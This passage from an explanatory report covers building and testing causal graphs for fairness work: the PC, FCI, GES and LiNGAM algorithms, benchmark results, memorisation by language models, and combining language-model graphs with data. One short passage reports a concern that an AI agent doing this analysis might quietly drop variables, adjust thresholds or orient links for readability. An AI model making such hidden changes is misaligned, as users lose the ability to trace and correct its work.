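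If experts still disagree, the modeller can keep more than one graph. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) recommends drawing a candidate graph for each rival position, while keeping everything the experts agree on the same in all of them. The colleague most likely to dispute the result should draw one of these, showing the causal structure under which the result fails. The modeller should settle on the set of graphs before estimating anything, then show the result under each one.

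Showing each graph's result separately is better than averaging them. For the health ministry's exercise programme, averaging a rise of 30 percentage points under one graph with no change under another would give a rise of 15 points, which neither graph supports.

The number of candidate graphs can grow quickly. Three disputed arrows give eight graphs, because each arrow may be present or absent. The paper treats two graphs as the same if they allow exactly the same sets of control variables. Under this rule, a study of how race affects lending would need two graphs to cover the dispute over whether race influences postcode, because the analyst should adjust for postcode only if it is a confounder.

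## Learning the graph from data

The experts in Rodrigues and colleagues' workshop ran out of time before they could discuss every pair of variables. A program can test all 66 pairs in a 12-variable graph within minutes. Causal discovery algorithms add assumptions to settle what observational data can't. The modeller then has to defend claims about the whole system, such as that no two of its variables share a hidden cause, instead of defending each arrow.

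### The PC algorithm on four variables

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, relies on independence tests. Suppose a car owner records four things every morning: whether the battery is flat, whether the tank is empty, whether the car fails to start, and whether the owner is late for work. The true graph has three arrows:

flat battery → car fails ← empty tank

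car fails → late

The algorithm sees only the records and works in four steps.

1. Link every pair. Four variables make six links, none of which has a direction yet.
2. Delete links. The program looks for pairs that are unrelated, first across all mornings, then among mornings with the same value of one other variable, then of two. Flat batteries and empty tanks are unrelated across all mornings, so their link goes. A flat battery does predict lateness, but not among mornings when the car failed, nor among mornings when it started. That link goes too, and so does the one between the tank and lateness.
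3. Orient colliders. The battery and the tank are both still linked to "car fails" but not to each other. If "car fails" were their common cause, or a step in a chain between them, they would correlate. They don't, so it must be a collider, and both arrows point into it.
4. Propagate. Only the link between "car fails" and "late" has no direction. If lateness made the car fail, "car fails" would also be a collider between the battery and lateness, and those two would be unrelated across all mornings. They became unrelated only when the program held "car fails" fixed, so the arrow must run from the car to lateness.

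Here the algorithm recovers the whole graph. It does much worse on the first graph in this report, matches ← smoking → tar → cancer. Step 2 correctly leaves three links:

matches — smoking — tar — cancer

There are no colliders, so steps 3 and 4 cannot direct any of the three edges. Four graphs fit the test results, one for each variable that could come first. In one of them, cancer causes tar in the lungs, and tar causes smoking. More data would not help, because every test already gave the right answer.

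With limited data, some tests will give the wrong answer, and one error can cause others. If the tank is hardly ever empty, the program may miss its link to the car. It then finds no collider, so it also can't tell the directions of the other two arrows. Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt, in *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both*, note that algorithms of this kind tend to miss more links than other algorithms do but add fewer false ones.

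### What the modeller has to assume

PC assumes *no hidden confounders*. Suppose heavy rain can stop the car from starting and can also slow the traffic, and the owner doesn't record the weather. If the car fails although the battery and tank are fine, it is probably raining, so the owner is more likely to be late. The battery therefore predicts lateness among mornings when the car failed, and PC keeps the link between the battery and lateness. It does the same for the tank. The final graph has false arrows from the battery and the tank to lateness, and the true link between the car and lateness has no direction.

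A related algorithm, FCI (fast causal inference), allows for hidden confounders. It leaves more of the graph undetermined, because many links could be due to a hidden cause.

PC and FCI both assume *faithfulness*: variables are unrelated only when the graph requires it, never because two effects happen to cancel. Suppose biased interviewers lower a group's chance of admission to a college by ten percentage points, while an outreach scheme for that group raises it by ten. Group membership and admission are then unrelated overall, so PC deletes the link between them in its first round of tests, and the discrimination disappears from the graph. PC then treats outreach as a collider, with an arrow from admission to outreach. Exact cancellation is rare, but a near-cancellation looks the same in a limited sample, and *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) warns that near-violations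 of faithfulness are common.

*Score-based* methods compare whole graphs instead of testing one independence at a time. A common score is

log-likelihood − (k/2) log n

where the log-likelihood measures how well the graph fits the data, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of cases. Adding an arrow never makes the fit worse, so the second term penalises complexity. Four variables allow 543 different graphs and 12 allow more than 10²⁶, so a program can't score them all. Greedy equivalence search (GES) starts with no arrows, makes whichever addition raises the score most until none helps, then tries deletions. It also assumes no hidden confounders, and the statistical model behind the score has to suit the data. Graphs in the same equivalence class normally get the same score, so GES can't orient the smoking example either.

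A third approach infers the direction of causal arrows from the noise. Suppose X and N are each 1 or −1, set by separate coin tosses, and Y = X + N. Predicting Y from X leaves the error N, which is independent of X. The best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2, which leaves the error X − Y/2. This error depends on Y, since it is 0 when Y is 2 or −2 but 1 or −1 when Y is 0. The approach therefore draws the arrow from X to Y.

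| Y | X and N | X − Y/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | both 1 | 0 |
| 0 | one is 1, the other −1 | 1 or −1 |
| −2 | both −1 | 0 |

The error is always 0 when Y is 2 or −2 and never 0 when Y is 0, so it depends on Y. Only X → Y is therefore consistent with a linear equation plus independent noise. If X and N both followed a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the error would be independent of the predictor in both directions, and this test could not tell them apart. LiNGAM, the best-known method of this type, therefore assumes non-Gaussian noise. It also assumes that effects are linear, noise is additive and there are no hidden confounders. Other versions allow curved effects as long as the noise is additive, which can depend on the scale. For example, noise that is additive for the logarithm of income is not additive for income.

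The newest methods are neural networks. Their developers generate many artificial systems with known graphs and train the network to predict each system's graph from its data. Blöbaum and colleagues, who built one of these networks, point out that it faces the same limits as other methods, and that its assumptions about real systems come from its training data.

| Method | Main assumptions | Output |
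|---|---|---|
| PC | No hidden confounders, faithfulness | Equivalence class |
| FCI | Faithfulness | Equivalence class that allows hidden confounders |
| GES | No hidden confounders, faithfulness, a suitable statistical model | Equivalence class |
| LiNGAM | No hidden confounders, linear effects, additive non-Gaussian noise | One graph |
| Pretrained network | The real system resembles the training systems | A probability for each arrow |

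These assumptions are easier to state than 66 separate judgements, and anyone can rerun the analysis with a different set. But they are harder for an expert to dispute. A doctor can say whether smoking is likely to affect sleep, but probably can't say whether any two effects in a medical dataset cancel out. The analyst can check some assumptions, such as whether the noise looks Gaussian, but usually can't rule out hidden confounders. Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) observe in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* that stronger assumptions allow more informative conclusions, and that every method needs some assumptions.

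### Tests where the truth is known

Researchers need real systems with known graphs to test whether the assumptions hold well enough in practice, but such systems are scarce. Most standard test networks, such as a 37-variable model of intensive-care monitoring, provide only simulated data, according to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026). One exception is a dataset on 11 signalling proteins in human cells, which includes experiments that directly changed some of the proteins.

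*The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two more exceptions, a light tunnel and a wind tunnel that the researchers built. A computer can set many of each device's variables, such as lamp brightness or fan speed. The researchers wrote down a causal graph for each device and checked it by experiment.

In *CausalArena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 18 discovery methods on these and other datasets. They scored each learned graph by F1, which combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. A perfect graph scores 1. As a control, they put the variables in random order and used regression to predict each one from those before it. The table shows results from purely observational data. GIES is a variant of GES that can also use interventions, and TabCausal and FoundCause are pretrained networks.

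| F1, observational data | Light tunnel | Wind tunnel | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| PC | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| GIES | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| LiNGAM | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| FoundCause | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

No method in the table does well on all three systems, and on the proteins even the best is only slightly better than random order. A method chosen for its success on the light tunnel could easily do poorly on the next dataset.

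The type of error also matters. LiNGAM's scores on the light tunnel imply that it reported 22 arrows, of which 19 were right, but the true graph has 57. Someone who checked only the reported arrows would miss the 38 it wrongly left out, and leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than including one. FoundCause made the opposite error on the same device and reported about 500 false arrows.

Interventional data helps some methods. TabCausal's average score over the seven datasets that include interventions rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it could use them. GIES improved from 0.18 to 0.37 on the protein data but did not improve on the wind tunnel data.

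Collecting more observations did little to improve the learned graphs in simulated systems with 30 variables. When the number of cases increased from 1,000 to 10,000, PC's score stayed at 0.31 and LiNGAM's at about 0.2, while FoundCause's rose from 0.64 to 0.66.

FoundCause shows how much a method's reputation depends on the test. It scored highest of the 18 methods on observational data from each of Li and colleagues' three families of artificial systems, with scores between 0.52 and 0.63. On their 13 real datasets it averaged 0.21, compared with 0.20 for random order. In Blöbaum and colleagues' own evaluation, on 14 real and partly simulated datasets, FoundCause came first with 0.53, ahead of 0.52 for the best older method and 0.45 for PC. The two evaluations don't directly contradict each other, because the datasets differ and Blöbaum and colleagues averaged FoundCause's predictions over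 ten runs and pruned the result. But together they make it hard to say how well the network would perform on a new dataset.

FoundCause did better on a simpler task. Given two real variables and the information that one causes the other, it chose the right direction for 78 of 102 pairs, while random guessing would average 51.

Detecting hidden confounders is much harder. Blöbaum and colleagues hid 15 per cent of the variables in their 14 datasets and tested how well algorithms could identify which pairs of the remaining variables shared a hidden cause. FoundCause scored an F1 of 0.09 and FCI scored 0.06. For now, modellers can't expect an algorithm to find hidden confounders.

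### How simulations gave away the answer

For years, discovery methods looked better than this, partly because of a flaw in the simulated data that Reisach and colleagues explained in 2021. Suppose a researcher simulates the chain X → Y → Z by setting each variable equal to its parent plus noise of variance 1. Each step adds noise, so the variances of X, Y and Z are 1, 2 and 3. Sorting the variables by variance then reveals the causal order without any causal reasoning.

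In many simulations, variables later in the causal order tended to have higher variance, and Reisach and colleagues showed that sorting by variance and then running regressions could match some leading algorithms. In real data, a variable's variance depends on its units. Recording a height in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000 but doesn't change its place in the causal order.

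Researchers responded by rescaling every variable to the same variance before running the algorithms, and some methods lost much of their apparent accuracy. NOTEARS, which had been one of the most influential, can't be used to determine which of two rescaled variables causes the other, as Blöbaum and colleagues note. In Li and colleagues' more varied simulations, it scored 0.28, the same as random order, though it produced far fewer false arrows. Researchers have also designed ways to generate artificial systems without such patterns, and physical devices such as the light tunnel avoid simulated data altogether.

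If a pretrained network is tested on systems from the same kind of generator as its training systems, it can do well by recognising the generator. Published tests may also end up in the training data of later networks. Li and colleagues have therefore released only half of their 1,200 artificial systems and kept the rest for later tests. This protects against memorising particular systems, but a network could still benefit from having trained on similar ones.

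### Graphs learned from fairness data

For a decade, researchers have used learned graphs to judge whether discrimination has occurred. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) analysed Adult, a widely used dataset of American census records, with a graph built by a causal discovery program called TETRAD. It estimated the effect of sex on income at 0.025 along the direct path and 0.175 along paths through marital status. Using a threshold of 0.05, it concluded that there was no direct discrimination against women but significant indirect discrimination.

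*Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira et al., 2026) runs PC, GES and FCI on the same dataset to test how much the graph depends on the algorithm.

- PC found a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect paths, for example through marital status and working hours.
- GES produced a much sparser graph. It kept a directed path from sex to salary but had none from race.
- FCI found no fully directed path from sex, race or age to salary. The only one it found from the four attributes they examined started at marital status.

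An auditor who used only GES could report that race has no effect on income. Zanna and colleagues recommend saying only that the analysis found no path from race under its assumptions. They also note that the dataset omits inherited wealth, unequal access to education and discrimination, any of which could matter.

The three results don't contradict one another as much as they seem to. FCI allows for hidden confounders, so its failure to direct a path doesn't mean it found no influence. But this makes PC's result less reassuring, because PC could draw its arrows only by assuming there were no hidden confounders. The comparison shows that the choice of algorithm matters. We can't tell from it which graph is closest to the truth, because nobody knows the true graph for these data.

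Modellers can narrow the options by giving the algorithm background knowledge. Cohausz and colleagues recommend dividing the variables into three tiers. Sensitive attributes such as ethnicity come first, and nothing can influence them. The target, such as admission to a university, comes last and can't influence anything. The other variables go in between. In a graph with 12 variables, of which two are sensitive and one is the target, these rules settle the direction of any arrow between 29 of the 66 pairs of variables. Most of the remaining pairs are between variables in the middle tier, such as education, occupation and working hours.

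In a later evaluation, *Causal Graphs and Fairness in Machine Learning*, Cohausz and colleagues (2025) found that this knowledge made both the learned graphs and the fairness assessments based on them more accurate. Supplying it takes almost no extra work, because anyone who assesses fairness must already know which attributes are sensitive and what the target is. Constantinou, Guo and Kitson (2021) compared ten ways of adding expert knowledge to discovery algorithms and remarked that few people combine the two in practice.

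Background knowledge doesn't remove the need for the other assumptions. Cohausz and colleagues describe a professor who marks one gender down in a course. Motivated students do better both in that course and in a second course, where the marking is fair. Suppose the professor marks women down and the dataset doesn't record motivation. Among students with the same mark in the biased course, the women tend to be more motivated, so they do better in the fair one. An algorithm is likely to draw an arrow from gender to results in the fair course, and an auditor could conclude that the fair course discriminates.

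The rule that the target comes last is correct in this example, but it contributes to the error. It excludes an arrow from the fair course back to the biased one, which could otherwise explain the data, so a score-based method needs the arrow from gender to fit the data.

The college with biased interviewers and an outreach scheme would produce the same pattern of independences as the fair course. In both cases, the sensitive attribute is unrelated to the outcome overall but related to it among people with the same value of a third variable. Only the college discriminates in the decision the auditor is examining, but independence tests can't tell the two cases apart. The verdict therefore depends on whether the modeller finds a cancellation or a hidden confounder more plausible. Software by Cohausz and colleagues flags cases in which the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, so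 that a person can investigate them.

### Learning the variables too

All these algorithms need a list of variables. Photographs and neural network activity may not come with a useful one, because a single pixel, for example, seldom represents anything that someone would want to change. Researchers in *causal representation learning* try to recover both the underlying variables and the arrows between them from raw data.

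Without further assumptions, this is impossible even in very simple cases. Suppose two hidden variables, Z1 and Z2, determine every image in a dataset. Z1 is the height of an object and Z2 is its brightness, and they are independent, each with a normal distribution of variance 1. Now define two new variables:

V1 = (Z1 + Z2)/√2

V2 = (Z1 − Z2)/√2

Like height and brightness, V1 and V2 are independent, are normally distributed with variance 1, and together determine every image. An algorithm given only images has no basis for choosing height and brightness over these two mixtures. The same ambiguity arises in interpretability, where a researcher can describe a network's activity in many coordinates.

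*Identifiability theorems* give conditions that would remove the ambiguity. A typical theorem requires that each image correspond to only one set of values of the hidden variables, and that the data include interventions on those variables. In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2023), Squires and colleagues proved that when all the relationships are linear, one intervention on each hidden variable is enough to recover the variables and their graph, apart from the variables' order and scale. If any variable lacks an intervention, different models can fit all the data equally well.

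The requirement that every hidden variable receive its own intervention is demanding. An experimenter may be able to change one factor at a time in a simulator or a laboratory, but a lender can't do so with the hidden causes of repayment. It would also be hard to know that each hidden variable had received its own intervention before knowing what the variables were.

Another option is to assume that each hidden variable affects several measured ones in a recognisable way, much as Saulus and colleagues do when they require anchor neurons. Zheng and colleagues discuss an example from psychology in which almost 20,000 people answered 50 questions, ten for each of five personality traits such as extraversion. An algorithm that allows for hidden variables grouped many of the questions for the same trait under common hidden causes, as psychologists would expect. It also drew arrows between the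 hidden variables and between some of the answers.

Zheng and colleagues warn that the meaning of these hidden variables is unsettled. One may correspond to a known trait, mix several traits, or reflect a style of answering, such as a tendency to agree with every statement. It could also result from the method's assumptions. The algorithm returns only labels such as L1 and L6, so a psychologist still has to decide what they stand for.

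## Asking a language model for the graph

A discovery algorithm sees only columns of data, so it would return the same graph if someone renamed "smoking" to "X3". A language model can use what the names mean. Given a list of variables, it can propose a causal graph in seconds, with no data and no workshop. Researchers use language models in three main ways:

- **Pair by pair.** A program asks about each pair of variables separately, which takes 66 requests for 12 variables.
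- **All at once.** The model sees the whole list and proposes every arrow. In another version, it names the variables that nothing else influences and works outward from them.
- **Together with a discovery algorithm.** The model's answers constrain what the algorithm can learn from the data, or the data decide which of the model's suggestions to keep.

### From a prompt to an arrow

Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, print their prompts in full. One task covers 11 variables related to Alzheimer's disease, including age, sex, brain volume and the score on a cognitive test. In outline, the prompt for a whole graph contains:

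1. A role: the model is an expert on Alzheimer's disease.
2. The variables, each with a short description.
3. Rules: list direct causes only, avoid loops, include an arrow only when a clear mechanism supports it, and copy the names exactly.
4. A format: one arrow per line, such as "Sex -> Brain Volume".

A program turns each line into an arrow if it recognises both names. It collects three draft graphs, then asks the model to merge the best two and correct the result. Finally, it adds the surviving arrows one at a time, starting with those that appeared in the most drafts, and skips any that would complete a loop. A simpler prompt, for a single pair, asks the model to choose between "X causes Y", "Y causes X" and "no causal relationship", and its choice determines the arrow.

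Under the rule about mechanisms, the model should leave out an arrow when in doubt, but Tennant and colleagues recommend that human modellers include it.

Nagesh and colleagues tested three ways of asking GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, for a causal graph, and ran each five times. Asking for the whole graph gave the best average F1 score, 0.69, compared with 0.59 for asking about pairs of variables. They then used each graph to judge whether sex affects the cognitive score. In the reference graph it does, through brain volume. The whole-graph method got this wrong in all five runs, mostly because it left out every arrow from sex. The other two methods had lower F1 scores but gave the right verdict in three of their ten runs, so average F1 would have been a poor guide for an auditor choosing a method for this question.

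### Better at directions than at links

Language models and discovery algorithms tend to make different mistakes. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2026) compared them on 26 published networks. The language models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, and the algorithms had 10,000 simulated cases per network.

| | Algorithms | Language models |
|---|---|---|
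| True links found | 80% | 60% |
| Correct direction, among the links found | 77% | 96% |

The smoking example shows why the two complement each other. The PC algorithm found the three links among matches, smoking, tar and cancer but could not determine any of their directions, which anyone who knows what the words mean can supply.

Deciding whether a link belongs in the graph is harder, because it depends on the other variables. If smoking causes cancer only through tar, the graph needs no direct arrow from smoking to cancer, but a model asked only about that pair can easily propose one. Of the false arrows that the language models proposed, 31 per cent were indirect effects of this kind and only 7 per cent were true arrows reversed.

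*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery* (Tench and Demeester, 2026) found a similar pattern with GPT-5 nano, a small model. Across five networks, it was right about direction 93.3 per cent of the time and about whether a causal relationship existed 66.4 per cent of the time. On a network about property investment, it was right about whether a relationship existed 43.9 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. Some of the model's errors were reasonable. For example, a doctor might expect a kinked breathing tube to affect blood bypassing the lungs, but it has no effect in Alarm, the 37-variable model of intensive-care monitoring.

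When Kitson and Constantinou averaged the two sources with equal weight, the combined graph beat the better of the two on 22 of the 26 networks. But the comparison may overstate how well both sources perform. The simulated data came from the reference graphs, so the algorithms faced no hidden confounders. Kitson and Constantinou had Claude Opus 4.6 disguise the variables so that the language models wouldn't recognise the networks. For example, "asia" became "endemic_travel". But Claude Opus 4.6 had the true graph when it wrote the new names and descriptions, so it could have put hints in them.

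*Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (2026) tests GPT-5.2 on real obstetric data, comparing its graphs with one drawn by experts. GPT-5.2 captured more of the experts' arrows than algorithms that used the data alone, but it also added more false ones.

### Remembering the answer

Many test networks have been public for decades, so a language model may have seen the correct graph during training. One of the most popular is Asia, an eight-variable network about lung disease. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of these graphs GPT-4 could reproduce. The team, which is not the one behind Crome, gave GPT-4 a network's name, sometimes with part of the network, and asked for the rest. The table shows F1 scores when GPT-4 saw none of the arrows.

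| Network | Variables, from the name alone | Arrows, from the name and variables | Arrows, from the name alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Child | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Insurance | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Alarm | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Each of four recent graphs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last column is the clearest evidence of memorisation, since nobody could work out the Earthquake network from its name. The middle column is more ambiguous, because a model that had never seen the Cancer network might still know that smoking causes cancer.

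The zeros are also hard to interpret. GPT-4 was given the 11 variables of a recent Alzheimer's graph. It scored 0 on the memory test, which asked it to list the arrows of the named dataset, and 0.56 when asked in the ordinary way which variables influence which. The 0 may therefore reflect a refusal or an answer in the wrong form, rather than a lack of information about the subject.

Tench and Demeester asked GPT-5 nano to write out five networks from their names. It reproduced Asia almost perfectly, omitting only a variable that combines two diseases. It got two of 15 arrows right for a network about football, and none for the property network. For a network about respiratory disease, it listed 20 variables, only five of which were among the network's 16. For Alarm it returned an empty list, which could be a refusal rather than an inability to reproduce the network. GPT-4 had named all of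 Alarm's variables.

KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026), in *DMCD*, present evidence against memorisation. Their method has GPT-5.2 draft a graph from descriptions of the variables and then revise it after independence tests on the data. They ran four checks:

- GPT-5.2 could not complete distinctive sentences from the papers that had published the test graphs.
- Given a dataset's variables, it could not name the paper that had used them.
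- When they removed the descriptions of 33 variables from a simulated chemical plant, leaving only names like X1, the F1 score fell from 0.21 to 0.07.
- When they renamed the variables of a weather dataset and reworded the descriptions, the score stayed high, at 0.79 compared with 0.75 before. On most of their computer-monitoring datasets it also held up.

The fourth check is the most convincing because it removes the wording that a memorised answer would probably depend on. KaPatel and colleagues work for a company that sells a system containing the method, so an independent replication would be useful. Their results are compatible with GPT-4's recall of Cancer and Earthquake, because the datasets they used are much less famous than those two.

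A high score on Asia is a poor guide to how a model will do on a graph nobody has published, such as one for a newly deployed AI system, because the model may have memorised Asia. Someone who wants a graph of the causes of lung cancer can still use a memorised one if it is correct.

### Graphs published after training

Srivastava and colleagues compared the PC algorithm, GPT-4 and a combination of the two on simulated data. They used four graphs that experts had helped to build and that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended in 2021. Two of the graphs are about Covid, one is about Alzheimer's disease and one is about bus delays in Sweden.

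| F1 | PC alone | GPT-4 alone | PC with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid, lungs (11 variables) | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's (11 variables) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Bus delays (11 variables) | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Covid, whole body (63 variables) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

GPT-4 scored 0.93 on Asia when asked in the same way. Memorisation probably explains part of the difference, but the new graphs are also harder to agree on. The five experts who drew the Alzheimer's graph disagreed substantially. The final version keeps every arrow that at least two of them supported, so a sixth expert might also have scored below 0.93.

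The combined method uses GPT-4's graph as a constraint. PC cannot delete a link in that graph, and the method fixes GPT-4's directions before PC directs the remaining links. A false arrow can therefore remain despite evidence against it. Suppose GPT-4's graph has an arrow directly from a flat battery to the car owner being late. PC deleted that link when it used only the owner's records, but the combined method requires PC to keep it.

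The researchers also tried forbidding arrows. Forbidding those that experts had ruled out in the bus network raised the score from 0.67 to 0.70. But forbidding three quarters of the pairs that GPT-4 had not linked lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.56 on the smaller Covid graph and from 0.62 to 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph. The absence of an arrow from a language model's answer is therefore weak evidence that the arrow should be missing from the graph.

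None of these researchers asked a model newer than GPT-5.2 for a graph, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Today's best models may make fewer errors, but their training data is also more likely to include these four graphs. Srivastava and colleagues recommend building new tests from each year's research papers.

### When the model and the data disagree

A program can examine each disagreement instead of relying on either source by default. In *CauScientist* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model suggests adding, removing or reversing an arrow, and the program accepts the change only if it improves the graph's statistical score. Graphs from Qwen3-32B alone had an average of 61.8 errors on Alarm, counting missing, extra and reversed arrows, while an empty graph would have had only 46. Starting from the better of a learned graph and the model's own, and checking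 each change, reduced the errors to 17.8.

That rule can fail when the data are only observational. Reversing an arrow in the smoking example often leaves the score unchanged, and the program would then reject a correct suggestion about direction. Peng and colleagues avoided this by including data from experiments on every variable, which a lender or hospital seldom has.

Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*, give the language model a vote instead. GPT-4o first writes rules for the dataset, such as that age may influence a test result but not the reverse. It then judges every possible arrow ten times, accepts those with at least seven votes and checks them against the rules. Meanwhile, the GES algorithm learns a graph from the data. The method keeps the arrows on which both graphs agree and scores each disputed one:

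score = 0.40 × improvement in fit + 0.25 × reduction in unexplained dependence + 0.35 × GPT-4o's support

GPT-4o's support counts for less when its explanations vary. The method puts all three terms on the same scale, where 0 is the average for disputed arrows. It accepts an arrow if its score is positive and the arrow doesn't complete a loop.

Suppose an arrow gets −0.5 for fit, −0.2 for dependence and 1 for GPT-4o's support. Its weighted score is −0.20 − 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.10, so the method accepts it. The arrow is in the graph because of GPT-4o's support, even though the data supported it less than they supported the average disputed arrow.

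| F1 | GES alone | GPT-4o alone, with descriptions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coma | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Milk filtration | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Alzheimer's | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Cerebral palsy | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Walking | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.68 |

The combination performed best on four datasets. On the fifth, GPT-4o did badly and the combination was worse than using the data alone. Someone with a new dataset and no reference graph wouldn't know which result to expect.

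Batool and colleagues also checked for memorisation by asking GPT-4o to name each dataset's variables. It named all 11 proteins in the signalling dataset that discovery researchers often use, so they left that dataset out of their main results. GPT-4o named at most four variables from any dataset in the table. They acknowledge that this check doesn't rule out that the model had already seen the graphs.

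### Does a model's answer count as evidence?

In *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, Zheng and colleagues, including Peter Spirtes, one of the inventors of the PC algorithm, argue that AI agents can help with the work around causal discovery but should not supply arrows, directions or constraints. They reason that when a graph combines data with an agent's suggestions, an arrow could come from the data, the model's training text, the wording of the prompt, a common scientific belief or an invented mechanism. These sources are hard to tell apart in the finished graph, so nobody can judge how well supported the arrow is.

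They are also concerned about smaller interventions. An agent might drop a variable, adjust a threshold until a hidden cause appears, or direct an ambiguous link to make the graph easier to read. They propose five design rules:

- *Separation:* the agent's suggestions stay outside the discovery algorithm.
- *Visibility:* users can see every assumption and every change to the data.
- *Traceability:* each part of the graph links back to the data, settings and decisions behind it.
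- *Reversibility:* users can undo any step the agent supported.
- *User approval:* background knowledge becomes a constraint only if a user or expert accepts it.

Their own software follows these rules. An agent can explain FCI's assumptions and start the program, but no language model takes part in the calculations. They leave open whether future models with formal guarantees could do more.

The opposing view is that modellers already accept expert opinion, and that a language model trained on the scientific literature summarises that opinion reasonably well. KaPatel and colleagues describe language models as proxies for human experts and note that experts' graphs also vary with their background and starting assumptions. Experts can't always separate what they learned from data from what their colleagues believe, either. Most of the published graphs that Deng and Du examined came with no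 stated support for their arrows, so a language model that gives a reason for each arrow could be an improvement.

Some evidence suggests that language models can draw causal graphs similar to people's. *InsightFlow* (2026) compared causal graphs of 46 therapy sessions drawn by a language model and two people. The model's graphs scored 0.38 to 0.46 for similarity to the human ones, within the range of 0.37 to 0.53 for the two people's graphs compared with each other. But the measure compares the overall shape of graphs, so two graphs can score high without having the same arrows. The model was also summarising what patients had said, which is easier than knowing what causes what.

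Comparing a language model with experts is reasonable for well-studied subjects. But asking one model ten times is more like asking one expert ten times than asking ten experts, and different models may share the same mistakes because they were probably trained on many of the same papers. Where little literature exists, there is no expert opinion to summarise, which is a particular concern when the graph is meant for judging a new AI system.

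Zheng and colleagues' objection is strongest against methods that merge the language model's graph with the learned graph and keep only the result. A modeller can partly answer it by also saving the two graphs separately and recording which one each arrow came from. Repeating the request in different words would reveal some of the arrows that depend on the prompt. Zheng and colleagues' approval rule also lets an expert adopt a model's suggestion, but an expert who reviews a finished draft may not notice what is missing.

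None of this separates an established finding from a common belief. Published graphs differ on whether to include an arrow from race to where people live, and a fairness verdict can depend on that arrow. A language model asked about it may repeat whichever view was more common in its training text.

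## Testing the graph and measuring the cost of an error

Data can contradict some parts of a causal graph, whether the graph came from experts, an algorithm or a language model. An auditor would check those parts first, because the checks take little effort. For the assumptions that data can't test, the auditor can calculate how much the conclusion would change if they were wrong. A developer who still doesn't know which graph is right can try to build a system that is acceptable under several. Most of these methods come from research on fairness.

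### Counting failed independences

A causal graph implies that each variable is unrelated to its non-descendants among cases in which its parents have the same values. The graph of the car that won't start was

flat battery → car fails ← empty tank

car fails → late

The graph implies that flat batteries and empty tanks are independent of each other, and that each is independent of lateness among mornings with the same value of "car fails".

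This kind of test would catch some of the errors described earlier. For example, one modeller in Ma and colleagues' study reversed the arrow from salary to car purchases. The resulting graph implies that race and car purchases are unrelated, but the data would show that they are related.

In a larger graph, some tests will probably fail even if every arrow is right. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) point out in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* that no general-purpose independence test keeps its false-alarm rate at the stated level for every kind of data. Hidden confounders cause further failures. The researchers checked three graphs they treated as correct, using tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

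| System | Variables | Arrows | Independences that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in human cells | 11 | 19 | 8% |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 6 | 9 | 50% |
| Services in a cloud application | 39 | 40 | 22% |

An auditor who expected 5 per cent would reject all three. For a better standard, Eulig and colleagues keep the pattern of arrows but shuffle the names of the variables, then count the failures for each shuffled graph. The comparison is fair because a shuffled graph implies as many independences as the original, and each test holds as many variables fixed. They reject the original if more than 5 per cent of the shuffled graphs do at least as well.

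The car graph has 12 distinct versions. With enough data for every test to give the right answer, they would do as follows:

| Failed independences (out of 3) | Number of versions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (the true graph) |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 |

Suppose a modeller swaps "car fails" and "late" by mistake. The resulting graph fails two tests, and four of the 12 versions do at least as well, so the auditor rejects it. But even the true graph can't pass convincingly, because a random shuffle has a one in 12 chance, or 8 per cent, of producing it. Eulig and colleagues therefore first check whether more than 5 per cent of the shuffled graphs imply the same independences as the original. If so, this method can't falsify the graph. This is the case for the car graph because it is so small.

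All three graphs in the first table passed. About 3 per cent of the shuffled protein graphs did as well as the original, and almost none did for the other two systems. The graph that LiNGAM learned from the protein data also passed, but those learned by two other discovery algorithms were not significantly better than shuffled ones. A pass is weaker evidence for a learned graph, because the algorithm may have built it from the same independences that the test checks.

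The test can miss a fair number of errors. Eulig and colleagues simulated experts who left out, reversed or added arrows. On the real systems, the test on average rejected these graphs once there were at least half as many errors as true arrows, or about ten errors for the protein graph. In some simulated systems, it rejected them only once errors outnumbered true arrows.

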